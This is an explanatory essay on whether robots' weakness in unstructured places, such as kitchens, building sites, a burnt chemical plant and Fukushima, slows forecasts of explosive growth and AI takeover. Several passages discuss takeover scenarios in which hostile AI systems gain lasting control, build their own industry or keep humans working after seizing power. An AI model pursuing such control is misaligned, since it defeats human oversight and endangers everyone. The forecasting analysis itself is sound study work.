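# Unstructured physical environments as a bottleneck in forecasts of AI takeover and explosive growth

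## Why forecasts of takeover and growth depend on robots

In many forecasts about advanced AI, AI systems first become able to do most of what people do at a computer, and within a few years robots under their control do most of what people do with their hands. This could lead to explosive growth, meaning that the world economy grows by roughly 30% a year or more. It could also lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. How long the move from computer work to physical work would take depends in part on how well robots can work in unstructured environments. These are places that nobody has arranged for a machine, such as a building site, a stranger's kitchen or a damaged factory, where objects, layout and events vary in ways the machine's makers did not specify.

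At the end of 2026, AI is much further along in thinking than in handling physical objects. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. Humanoid robots are still few. Installations worldwide reached 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026). *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports that only about a tenth of the humanoids built that year went into real-world applications, while the vast majority went to research, data collection and entertainment. Shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, but more than 60% of them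 still went to performance, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

Ordinary industrial robots are far more common than humanoids. Factories installed around 542,000 of them in 2024 (Kitson 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*). Most repeat a fixed task in a place that engineers have laid out for them. In *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2026) finds that robots still do best at the discrete tasks they were designed for and fail when they have to adapt. He reports that the humanoids of 2026 can finish a half marathon and dance at festivals, but have trouble getting down a street on their own and cannot do work that requires dexterity.

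### What a robot needs in order to act

VerWey divides a robot's hardware into five systems: structure, actuators, power supply, computers and sensors. Actuators are the motors and gears, or their hydraulic equivalents, that move the joints. An industrial arm typically has six or seven motors, runs on mains power and has few sensors beyond those that measure the angle of each joint. That is enough for handling car doors that always arrive in the same position. A humanoid has 20 to 30 motors or more and a battery of two to four kilowatt-hours. It needs cameras to find the door, balance sensors to stay upright and force sensors to detect when it has pushed too hard. All of these parts wear, so a working robot also depends on spare parts and on a person or another machine to fit them.

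A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. When a robot puts a cup on a shelf, for example, the policy receives a camera image and the current joint angles, then sends the motors a command for a small movement. It repeats this with new readings, often many times a second. If the cup slips, the slip appears in the next images, and a good policy responds by closing the fingers or starting again. Engineers used to write out every motion of an industrial arm in advance, but today the policy is usually a trained neural network.

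A common design for robot control is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs motor commands. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, which already links the word "cup" to what a cup looks like, and train it further to produce movements. Many of the examples for this further training come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while seeing through its sensors. The recordings pair the robot's camera images with what a competent operator did next. Models trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers, as Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

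People have used teleoperation to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. It matters to the forecasts because it tests a robot's body separately from its control policy. If a person can do a job by operating a machine remotely, the machine's body is good enough for that job, and an autonomous version lacks only the policy. If a skilled operator fails too, a better policy may not help.

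### Moravec's paradox

The gap between mathematics and housework fits an observation the roboticist Hans Moravec made in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to teach them to perceive and move about as well as a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made similar observations in the 1980s, and the idea became known as Moravec's paradox.

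In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that had until then run only reasoning programs. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalled that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot-control programs needed hours to find and lift a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. He judged that a six-month-old child would have done much better.

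The usual explanation for why physical skills are hard for machines is evolutionary. Seeing, walking and grasping feel effortless to people because natural selection worked on them for many millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. A simpler explanation is a lack of data. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that language models learned from an enormous stock of existing text, and that nothing comparable exists for movement. Trial and error is also riskier in the physical world, since a program that fails at driving can do far more damage than one that fails at a maths problem. If physical skills are inherently hard, progress could stay slow for a long time, but if the main shortage is recordings, money and more robots in the field should reduce it.

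The paradox is that how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a computer. Despite the word "impossible", it does not imply that machines will never catch up. *Mind Children* predicted humanlike performance on $10,000 personal computers in forty years, or around 2028, as Moravec recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). The paradox also gives no estimate of how long movement will lag behind reasoning, and it does not cover the price of motors or the time it takes to build a factory. Part of the original contrast has weakened, since Moravec listed perception among the hard things and Binder now counts vision among the problems that general-purpose training methods have solved.

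### Four premises

Authors who expect robots to follow soon after powerful AI rarely set the reasoning out in steps. Inference Magazine complains that narrative accounts of an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI systems improving AI, assume that superintelligent AI would "solve robotics" without listing what there is to solve. Put together from several forecasts, the inference has four premises:

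1. AI that can do cognitive work can also control a body well.
2. Adequate bodies exist already, or AI and engineers can design them quickly.
3. Industry can build these bodies in large numbers quickly.
4. Their owners can fit them into workplaces and keep them working.

The conclusion is that physical capability follows cognitive capability within a few years. All four premises could eventually come true and the conclusion still be false, because it requires all of them to come true within those few years. The premises are not independent, though, so it would be a mistake to put a separate probability on each and multiply. AI good enough to pilot a robot could also help design a better hand, plan a factory and diagnose a broken gearbox.

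Probably the largest disagreement about control is whether general intelligence carries over directly to movement. Binder argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, would already have the skills to run a machine. To do every remote job, including those of engineers and animators, it would need real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning. A reader's comment under the article in Inference Magazine argues that people learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, so an AI that could not do the same would hardly deserve to be called the product of an intelligence explosion. The article itself instead describes AI doing research on robot learning, which then yields better policies. This research requires physical trials, which are slow and expensive. An AI that could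 learn at the controls, as a new excavator driver does, would skip most of them.

The dispute over robot hardware is mostly about hands. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. He suggests that modest hardware should therefore be enough for a capable AI. However, a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one recent robot hand cited by Inference Magazine has 94 tactile sensors. The magazine doubts that today's hardware could do every human task, even with the best control. The prosthesis example is good evidence that much work needs little dexterity, but it is weaker evidence about other work, because amputees still have the rest of their body and often a second hand.

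The argument that robots will be built in large numbers rests on cost. A humanoid robot uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and Binder expects a price in the tens of thousands of dollars at automotive volumes. VerWey puts the current range at $50,000 to $500,000, although one child-sized model sells for around $13,500. Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that runs around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. It saves $5,040 over a 168-hour week, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. With returns like that, investors would put large sums into robot factories. But this payback time depends on good control and steady operation. A robot that worked at half a person's speed would take twelve weeks, which is still excellent, but one that needed a person at $30 an hour beside it all the time would never pay for itself.

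Unstructured environments matter most directly in the workplace. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like an influx of skilled labourers than like the car or the railway, because skilled workers fit into existing firms. He also expects firms to rebuild production around machines, with tools mounted directly on robot arms instead of gripped by fingers. Industrial robots became useful because firms rearranged workplaces around them, and if this could go far enough, robots might never have to master unstructured ones. But this is hard to do for some work, such as construction, which Binder lists alongside excavators and cranes as labour that an automated economy needs. Construction sites change every day and are exposed to the weather.

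### How forecasts of growth and takeover use the inference

At 3% a year, close to the recent rate, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. At 30% it doubles in under three. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects forecasts from AI insiders both below and above 30%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year, which would be extraordinary but short of the 30% that counts as explosive here. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" forecasts 30% or more, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Moll and Imas think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding but doubt that this will raise output so quickly.

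Binder calculates that physical output would double roughly every year if AGI existed and robots did all the labour in the US government's tables of what each industry buys from the others. This requires no new science, but it depends on all four premises because the calculation starts from an economy in which machines already do the work. He separately estimates that, during the transition, robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

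For takeover, the best-known example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, explains its reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Superintelligent systems obtain money, government support and existing car factories, and first build humanoid robots and other technologies that speed up later automation. Hostile systems have as much reason to build an industrial base as friendly ones, because with their own they could kill everyone "without the lights going out". In the scenario, converting industry takes about a year, compared with around three years in the United States in the Second World War. Alexander says he is sceptical of that speed, but only because of what he calls vague heuristics.

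Other accounts rely on human labour for at least part of the process. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, where Binder also works, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI better than the top human experts at remote work could use human labour to build its first robots. After that, she thought, machines could be running the chip factories, the repairs and the supply of raw materials "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years", though she was very uncertain about how hard the physical part would be. In her account, people are needed only until robots can replace them, and how long that takes still depends on the four premises.

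Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives human labour a larger role. In the first stage it describes, workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI watches them work and advises each of them in real time. Forethought's rough, speculative guess is that better-directed workers, better-run firms and a move of office staff into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace anyone. This stage requires only cognitive progress in AI and workers willing to follow its advice. After a takeover, AI systems that held power through money, persuasion or control of computer networks could likewise leave the mines and power stations to human workers. They would need capable robots only to do without those workers.

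## What makes surroundings unstructured and how errors add up

How capable those robots would have to be depends on where they worked, and engineers call quite different places "unstructured". *Real-time trajectory planning for automated vehicle safety and performance in dynamic environments* (2020), a paper on driverless vehicles, uses the word for ground without lanes and lists moving obstacles and unknown obstacles as separate categories. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) has a chart, adapted from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, that applies the word to settings where robots deal with the general public, such as shops, eldercare and private homes. An empty field is unstructured under the first definition but not the second, because it has no public in it.

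Under either meaning, variety is the problem. *Learning to Represent Surroundings, Anticipate Motion and Take Informed Actions* (2024), a thesis on robot learning, argues that engineers would have to write a prohibitively large set of rules by hand to cover the possible combinations. Even a tabletop has many. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied only the position of an object on an 11-by-11 grid, the height of the table (three values) and the camera's viewpoint (three values). That gives up to 1,089 combinations for one task, and the team ran 2,331 physical trials to cover three tasks. A fourth factor with ten values would have multiplied the number of combinations by ten. Simulation is cheaper, but the Stanford review warns that it often misses the unpredictability of real places and favours situations its makers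 have already prepared for.

### Seven dimensions of structure

It helps to break "unstructured" into seven separate questions.

- How varied are the objects? A robot that handles unfamiliar things has to work out how to grip each one and how much it weighs.
- Is the layout known? If not, the robot has to find things and choose where to stand.
- Are the materials soft or broken? Cloth changes shape when a gripper touches it, and a rusted bolt may snap when it should turn.
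- How good are the light and the footing? Smoke or darkness spoils the camera images, and rubble makes balance harder.
- Who else is there? People, animals and vehicles move according to plans the robot cannot see.
- Does the communications link hold? Without one, nobody can help from a distance. The Stanford review describes how jamming cuts off operators from military robots, which armies counter with more autonomy or with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the machine.
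- Can a mistake be undone? This depends on the task as much as the place, and it decides whether a second attempt is worth anything.

Some of these dimensions matter more than others. Citing earlier benchmarks, Liao and colleagues report that current robot policies usually perform worse when the camera or an object is moved than when the lighting or background changes. The four places below differ on most of the seven dimensions.

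| | Car factory | Mapped city street | Stranger's kitchen | Burnt chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Known parts | Varied, but the car only has to avoid them | Varied, and the robot has to handle them | Debris mixed with equipment |
| Layout | Fixed | Known, apart from roadworks | Unknown, though kitchens are alike | No longer matches the plans |
| Materials | Mostly rigid; cables and trim are soft | Almost no contact | Food, cloth, glass | Warped, corroded, broken |
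| Light and footing | Controlled | Night and bad weather | Good | Dark, wet, obstructed |
| Other agents | Trained staff | Many strangers | Residents, children, pets | Few |
| Communications | Reliable | Usually good | Usually good | Steel and concrete weaken radio |
| Mistakes | A stopped line or a scrapped part | Possibly a death | Mostly cheap, a few dangerous | A chemical release or a stranded robot |

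The car factory is the most structured of the four, but even there the wiring is awkward for machines. Road authorities arranged the street for drivers, and robotaxi companies such as Waymo add detailed maps, but other road users make it dangerous. Driving involves almost no manipulation, so success there is weak evidence about kitchens. A kitchen is well lit and has a flat floor, and most of the difficulty is in handling objects. The chemical plant is difficult on nearly every row of the table, although it has few bystanders.

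### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot must complete N steps to finish a job, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The whole job then succeeds with probability pᴺ. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the robot notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays failed, and the job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). For the job to succeed 99% of the time, the robot could leave only about one error unrepaired in 10,000 steps.

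In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same model to software agents, assuming a constant chance of failure in each minute that the task would take a human. An agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under this model, a robot that fails at 1% of steps has a half-life of about 69 steps, but the longest job it can finish 99% of the time is a single step. Requiring 99.9% reliability instead of 99% cuts the feasible length tenfold, as does each further "nine". At the pace of progress measured in early 2025, when feasible task length doubled every seven months, Ord estimated that agents would reach any given length at 99% reliability about four years after they reached it at 50%. That estimate was based on software and reasoning tasks, not robotics.

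Real errors are not independent, and for robots the result can be much worse than the formula suggests. *LADDER* (2026) tests this with simulated robot arms that put objects into containers. The jobs range from one placement to ten, and the objects stay the same size. A robot policy that received the full instruction completed 85.4% of single-placement jobs. If errors were independent, it would have completed 73% of two-placement jobs and 45% of five-placement jobs, but it completed 26.9% of the former and none of the latter. Much of this drop probably occurs because developers train these policies on short demonstrations, so a long instruction is unfamiliar from the start, before any errors accumulate.

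A second set-up avoids that problem. A vision-language model splits the instruction into single placements, checks a camera image after each attempt and orders a retry if the attempt failed. Success was 80.2% at one placement, 58.4% at two and 8.3% at five. If placements were independent, it would have been 64% at two and 33% at five. Part of the shortfall may come from the mix of tasks, since only longer jobs include some kinds, such as moving an object by way of an intermediate stop. But retries also helped less than independence would suggest. Half of the failed runs completed nothing more after the first 28% of the time allowed, and the policies often used the rest moving aimlessly around an object they could not reach. If the first grasp fails because the arm is badly placed, the second will probably fail for the same reason.

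Models also have trouble judging whether a task is finished. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model overall in *LADDER*'s tests of checking and planning, correctly classified 96.6% of unfinished placements but only 59.4% of finished ones. A robot relying on it would often redo finished work. The strongest system in the benchmark used GPT-6 Astra to choose among ready-made movements, without a learned policy. It succeeded in 62% of all episodes but took considerable time and computing.

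Errors can also arise between steps, when a robot seems to complete one step but ends up badly placed for the next. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that succeeded at 80% of single skills but only 19% of simulated tasks that combined 2 to 15 of them in different parts of a scene. The researchers traced 81 failures to the earliest uncorrected error in each. About half were local manipulation errors, a fifth were planning mistakes, and the remaining quarter were navigation errors, often because the robot reached the right area but stopped where its arm could not do the next step. Adding checks and corrections at these weak points, without changing the policy, raised success from 19% to 47% in simulation and from 5 to 13 of 20 runs on a real robot.

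Software agents sometimes succeed more often than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave agents chains of 20 dependent tasks, carried out through calls to simulated web services, and found success rates 33 percentage points above the product of the rates for the separate tasks. This is partly because the grader checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, and a typical successful run made just 14 calls, so N was really smaller than 20. The same is true of much physical work, because some errors, such as a crooked fork when laying a table, don't make the whole task fail.

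Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate, and concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates across tasks of different lengths are not enough to establish this. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 98%. Together they succeed 52% of the time at 100 steps and 42% at 200. Most of the hard jobs fail in the first hundred steps, so the second hundred look much safer even though each job's failure rate stays constant. To distinguish a falling failure rate from a mix of easy and hard tasks, Zhao looks at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For five frontier models in one data set, the results suggest that the failure rate does not fall, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In a newer data set,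 the result depends on how the testers obtained human working times.

For robots, it matters how failures are spread across homes. A fleet that succeeds in 90% of visits might fail occasionally in every home, or always work in nine homes and never in the tenth. In the second case, the owner can choose to serve only the homes where the robots work, but a forecast in which robots take over all physical work has to include the tenth home. Errors can also cluster in long runs of a single agent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of software agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption but finds that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet predict which. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes.

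### How many robots one person can supervise

The intervention rate is how often, per hour of work or per task, a person has to fix an error that a robot cannot fix itself. *Habilis-β* (2026), which introduces a vision-language-action model, measures this rate by letting a robot repeat a task for an hour and counting each time the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it.

If a robot needs six minutes of help every two hours, it takes up 5% of a person's time, so one person can look after at most 20 robots. In practice the number is lower, because several robots can need help at once. In the standard queueing model for one attendant and several machines, where calls come at random and vary in length, a robot in a group of 20 waits about 18 minutes for help, and three or four robots are stopped at any moment. With ten robots, the wait is about four minutes.

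Measurements of how much human help robots need vary a lot. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed a single robot on four tasks and calculated that ten such robots would take up between 9% and 31% of one operator's time, ignoring simultaneous calls for help. Industrial maintenance looks harder. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) cites a study of people fastening bolts by teleoperation at JET, a fusion experiment in England. They spent about 30% of their time on unplanned actions, mostly because of small misalignments, and single delays lasted from 12 seconds to more than ten minutes. If a machine did the planned part alone and called a person for the rest, one person could cover about three machines. The need for help can fall with use, because each correction is also a training example. In *ARMADA* (2025), two rounds of further training lowered the share of human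 intervention by 23 percentage points.

Whether the last 1% of failures matters for staffing depends on the kind of help they require. Take 1,000 robots that each attempt one task a minute, with six minutes of human work per failure. They need about 600 people at 90% success, 60 at 99% and six at 99.9%. If help can be remote and slightly delayed, 99% success saves most of the wages. But a lone robot at a rural pumping station needs somebody nearby all day whether it fails at 1% of its tasks or 30%. A robot that can't tell when it has failed needs a person to watch every task. So does a robot doing work such as lifting a patient, where help after a mistake comes too late. In these cases the robot saves labour only if the last 1% of failures is eliminated, and otherwise a $30,000 robot that could have paid for itself in six weeks never does.

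### Changing the place to suit the machine

Firms have mostly avoided these problems by rearranging the workplace, as with the car doors that always reach the robot in the same position. In a common warehouse design, mobile robots carry whole shelves across a floor closed to people and bring them to a worker, who picks out the item. Closing the floor removes the unknown layout and the bystanders, while the worker handles the variety of objects. "Lights-out" workshops go further, with machine tools that run all night on identical blanks until staff come in to refill the racks and clear any faults.

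Mining shows how far this can go outdoors. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including some equipped for autonomy but not yet running autonomously. China had 3,843 of them, up from 562 two years earlier according to Mining Technology. At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). However, an undated Mining Technology article puts the autonomous share of all mine trucks, surface drills and underground loaders at only about 4.2%.

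A mine is rough ground, but its owner controls who and what enters it. The *Autonomous mobile mining plant guideline* from NSW Resources, an Australian state regulator, defines an "autonomous operating zone" as a designated area for the machines. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* warns that combining autonomous machines with staffed mining can add further risks. A site also stays structured only as long as people keep its map correct. PACE Today describes a collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart, whose driver suffered minor injuries. The mine had not properly managed changes to the roads in its control system, and the driver did not know what the truck was about to do, despite a display in the cab meant to show its path.

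Some work is hard to rearrange in this way. Repairers deal with things that no longer match their design, and they have to go to wherever the fault is. In existing buildings, the walls and pipes rarely match the drawings exactly. In an emergency there is no time to prepare the site, and a fire or explosion may have destroyed whatever order it had. Better design could make repair easier. If a machine consists of modules that a simple robot can swap, the difficult repair can be done in a workshop where the lighting, tools and fixtures suit the robot. Most power stations and water mains in use today can't be taken apart so easily.

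Binder argues that an automated economy would not need to master most unstructured surroundings, because production requires dexterity only where people designed it for human hands. The fastest-growing economy in his calculation makes machinery, materials and energy, so it needs construction, machining and assembly, but not childcare. This is a strong argument against treating household robots as the test for explosive growth, because such an economy would not need robots that can work in a stranger's kitchen. He considers his estimate of a yearly doubling cautious, since it assumes American production methods from 2017, and methods designed for machines should be faster.

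The objection is that existing workers and machines would have to build the new workplaces first. Binder largely accepts this. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and thinks more people might crowd into factories while the boom lasts. In his model, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. But the model starts with AI that can already run the machines. If robots could not handle building sites at first, the limited supply of human builders would slow growth further in the early years.

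The rebuilding would continue for as long as the growth lasts. In an economy that doubles every year, about half of all plant is less than a year old at any time, so construction would remain a large part of the work. Builders could choose empty, level ground and put up the same factory repeatedly, which is far easier than refitting an old one. Prefabrication would move much of the assembly indoors, where parts arrive in known positions. People would still have to do the groundworks and connect each site to existing roads, pipes and power lines until robots could handle a site that changes every day.

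## What robots have done in disasters

Burnt factories, collapsed buildings and melted reactors are harder places to work than a building site. Robots have worked in them for 25 years because people often cannot. In 2001, crews sent ground robots into the wreckage of the World Trade Center to inspect the structure and search for victims (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026, *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*). In most such missions, a person controls the robot remotely. These missions are therefore evidence of what stops a robot in a messy place even when a human makes the decisions.

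### A valve in a burnt chemical plant

In late autumn 2024, two weeks after a fire at a German chemical plant, a highly explosive and shock-sensitive gas was found in a damaged reactor. The company halted production and set a safety radius of about 200 metres. To remove the danger, someone had to let an inert gas into the reactor by turning the lever of a valve beside it at least 45 degrees. Turning the valve was risky because sensitive condensate might have formed inside the reactor and could explode.

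*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark et al., 2026) describes how a task force of robotics researchers, emergency services and firefighters did the job with a remote-controlled vehicle. The reactor stood on an upper floor that might collapse, and the air might contain hydrochloric acid. A robot would have had great difficulty driving up the narrow staircase. The team chose the Telemax Hybrid, a tracked vehicle with an arm, because it was compact enough for people to carry upstairs. The other robots available from emergency services were too big and heavy.

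The robot's arm was too short. The team rehearsed on a similar valve in another building, with the lever 1.5 metres above the floor and about a metre away. The robot could reach it only by pushing itself up on its flippers, the small movable tracks at its corners, which might have tipped it over. So the plant's locksmith shop made an extension for the arm, with a loop of stiff metal rope at the end. A loop still works if the arm is slightly out of place, whereas a rigid gripper would have had to grasp the lever exactly and follow its arc. The team marked the tip with yellow tape to make it visible in poor light. They also fastened the tool firmly to the gripper, since dropping it might have set off the explosion.

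The operators worked from a raised position outside the safety radius, and the team put two radio repeaters on nearby roofs to reach the robot. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt had already built a box of extra equipment for the robot, with depth cameras, a laser scanner, thermal cameras and computers running software that assists the driver. They left it off because it had no protection against acid or water and needed a Wi-Fi link to the operators, which nobody could set up over that distance in the time available. The operators therefore had only three built-in cameras and a display of the robot's joint positions.

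The drive to the valve took about ten minutes, although the distance was short. The building was dark, with debris on the floor and pieces of metal hanging from the ceiling. A member of the plant's crisis team guided the operators, recognised the right reactor in the camera images and helped them pick out the right valve. The local fire brigade had planned to fly a drone indoors for a second view, but aborted the flight because the radio signal did not reach far enough into the building. Debris and pipes got in the way of the robot's arm, but with the extension the operators opened the valve. A second drone, flying outside, filmed a flow meter that confirmed the gas was going in. Afterwards the team had to decontaminate the robot and replace seals and tracks that the corrosive surroundings had damaged.

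A robot that anyone could buy, with no autonomy, did a dangerous job in a place close to the worst case on most dimensions of structure. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think that mapping software, collision avoidance and automatic driving to a chosen point would have made the job easier, and the slow approach supports their view. But the approach took ten minutes, a small part of the operation. People also carried the robot, rehearsed, made the tool and placed the repeaters, and faster driving would have saved none of that work.

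Recognition software might also have done worse there than in the laboratory. About a year later, the researchers returned to scan the building and photograph what the fire had left, including a badly deformed pair of pliers, fire extinguisher and door. Training images rarely include burnt objects like these, so the researchers expect the software to perform worse on them, though they have not yet tested this.

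### Melted fuel at Fukushima

The largest robotic clean-up in the world is at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. About 880 tons of debris, a mixture of fuel and reactor parts, remain inside, according to TerraDaily's *Snake-like robot unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026). Radiation keeps people away from the debris. Several early robots never came back, including the tracked robot Quince, which lost contact in Unit 2 in 2011 after its communication cable snagged, and a scorpion-shaped robot that got stuck on a rail in the same unit in 2017.

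The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has so far removed about 0.9 grams of debris in two rounds, about a billionth of the total, according to a Jiji Press report in nuclear-news' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). The time it took to get the debris is a better guide to working speed than the amount, because TEPCO wanted samples for analysis and planned to take less than 3 grams in the first round.

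TEPCO had planned to start removing melted fuel from Fukushima Daiichi in late 2021, according to The Star's *A robot will soon try to remove melted nuclear fuel* (2024). Workers were about to make the first attempt in August 2024, using a telescopic device with tongs at its tip, when they noticed that five of the pipes for pushing it into the reactor were in the wrong order and stopped, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024) reports that they resumed in September but stopped again because of trouble with the device's cameras. They extracted the sample on November 7, 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris sample extracted from Fukushima Daiichi reactor*. A second mission with the same kind of device began in April 2025, according to ABC News' *Robot starts 2nd mission to retrieve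 debris*.

For the third round TEPCO is using a much more capable machine, an arm 22 metres long that weighs 4.6 tons and has 18 axes of movement. The International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning, or IRID (2026), which had worked on this investigation since 2017, developed it. The arm enters the containment vessel, the steel shell around the reactor, through an existing opening with only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance. Nobody can rearrange the reactor to suit the machine. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) describes how engineers tried out the movements on full-size copies of the opening and wrote them into a program. The operators run that program from a control room and compare the arm's position with a virtual model of the surroundings.

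Component failures caused most of the problems. In April, TEPCO (2026) reported that water had seeped into a connector and interrupted communications. In July, when the arm was already connected to the reactor, the brake on one joint would not release. The engineers found nothing wrong with the control signals, cables or voltage, and concluded that the motor needed replacing. They had already replaced the joint drives during maintenance and tested them successfully.

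TEPCO also could not confirm in tests that the cameras had the radiation resistance the manufacturer had promised, and it could not get spares. It replaced the most exposed cameras with a model it had used in earlier work, but even these will not survive the full radiation dose of the job. A two-armed manipulator in the sealed box behind the reactor opening will have to replace them as they fail. If the tip of the main arm fails, TEPCO plans to cut it off and pull back the rest, which would end the investigation.

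The arm went in on October 2, 2026, after four postponements, according to Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). For the first three or four months, it is due to cut away rails and other obstacles with a high-pressure water jet and scan the interior. TEPCO expects to take the next sample, of several grams, by the end of March 2027. Large-scale removal will start at Unit 3 in the 2037 fiscal year at the earliest, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026). The layout inside is still poorly known. The same article reports that in March 2026, 15 years after the accident, a tiny drone filmed the bottom of Unit 3's reactor vessel, and TEPCO worked out from the pictures that it has a hole up to three metres across.

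Japan now wants to use AI in the Fukushima cleanup. *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026) reported in August that the government and TEPCO would launch a consortium to do this. According to a Korean account, *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026), the robots would work autonomously where radiation is too high for people. Candidates include drones that survey the buildings, robots that collect data, and arms that cut up and remove pipes. The industry ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. The partners were to set up the consortium by the end of 2026, so there are no results yet. The choice of tasks is sensible because surveying and clearing have to come before anyone can install the machines for large-scale removal.

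### Two fuel pools at the same plant

Work elsewhere on the site is going much better. Each reactor building has a pool of water that stores fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. The fuel in these pools did not melt, and the assemblies at Unit 2 are still intact. In June 2026 TEPCO began to empty the Unit 2 pool, which held 587 spent assemblies and 28 unused ones. Radiation on the pool floor reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, too much for long shifts, so operators use a remote-controlled crane to load the assemblies one by one into a transport container, according to nuclear-news' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). By mid-August they had moved all the unused assemblies and seven spent ones, according to nuclear-news' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). TEPCO planned to pause from October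 to check equipment and make room in the plant's common pool, and it hopes to finish by March 2029.

Jiji Press's *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026) quotes workers who attribute the smooth removal to preparation. They had practised repeatedly with dummy assemblies of almost the same shape and weight as the real ones. Such practice is possible only when operators know in advance what they will handle. The assemblies are rigid, nearly identical and in known positions, but melted fuel has none of these properties.

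Comparing the pool with the melted fuel doesn't isolate the effect of disorder, because the melted fuel is also more radioactive and far harder to reach. Unit 1 offers a better comparison. It has a similar pool, with 392 assemblies, at the same plant and under the same owner, but a hydrogen explosion wrecked the building's upper floors in 2011. *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that wreckage still covers those floors and that TEPCO has to clear it before removing the fuel. Unit 2 had no such explosion, so much of the difference between the two pools comes from disorder and hardly any from the skill of the operators or the capability of their machines. Disorder also creates work that has little to do with robots, such as constructing new storage buildings for Unit 1's radioactive rubble fast enough to keep pace with the clearing.

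### What competitions have tested

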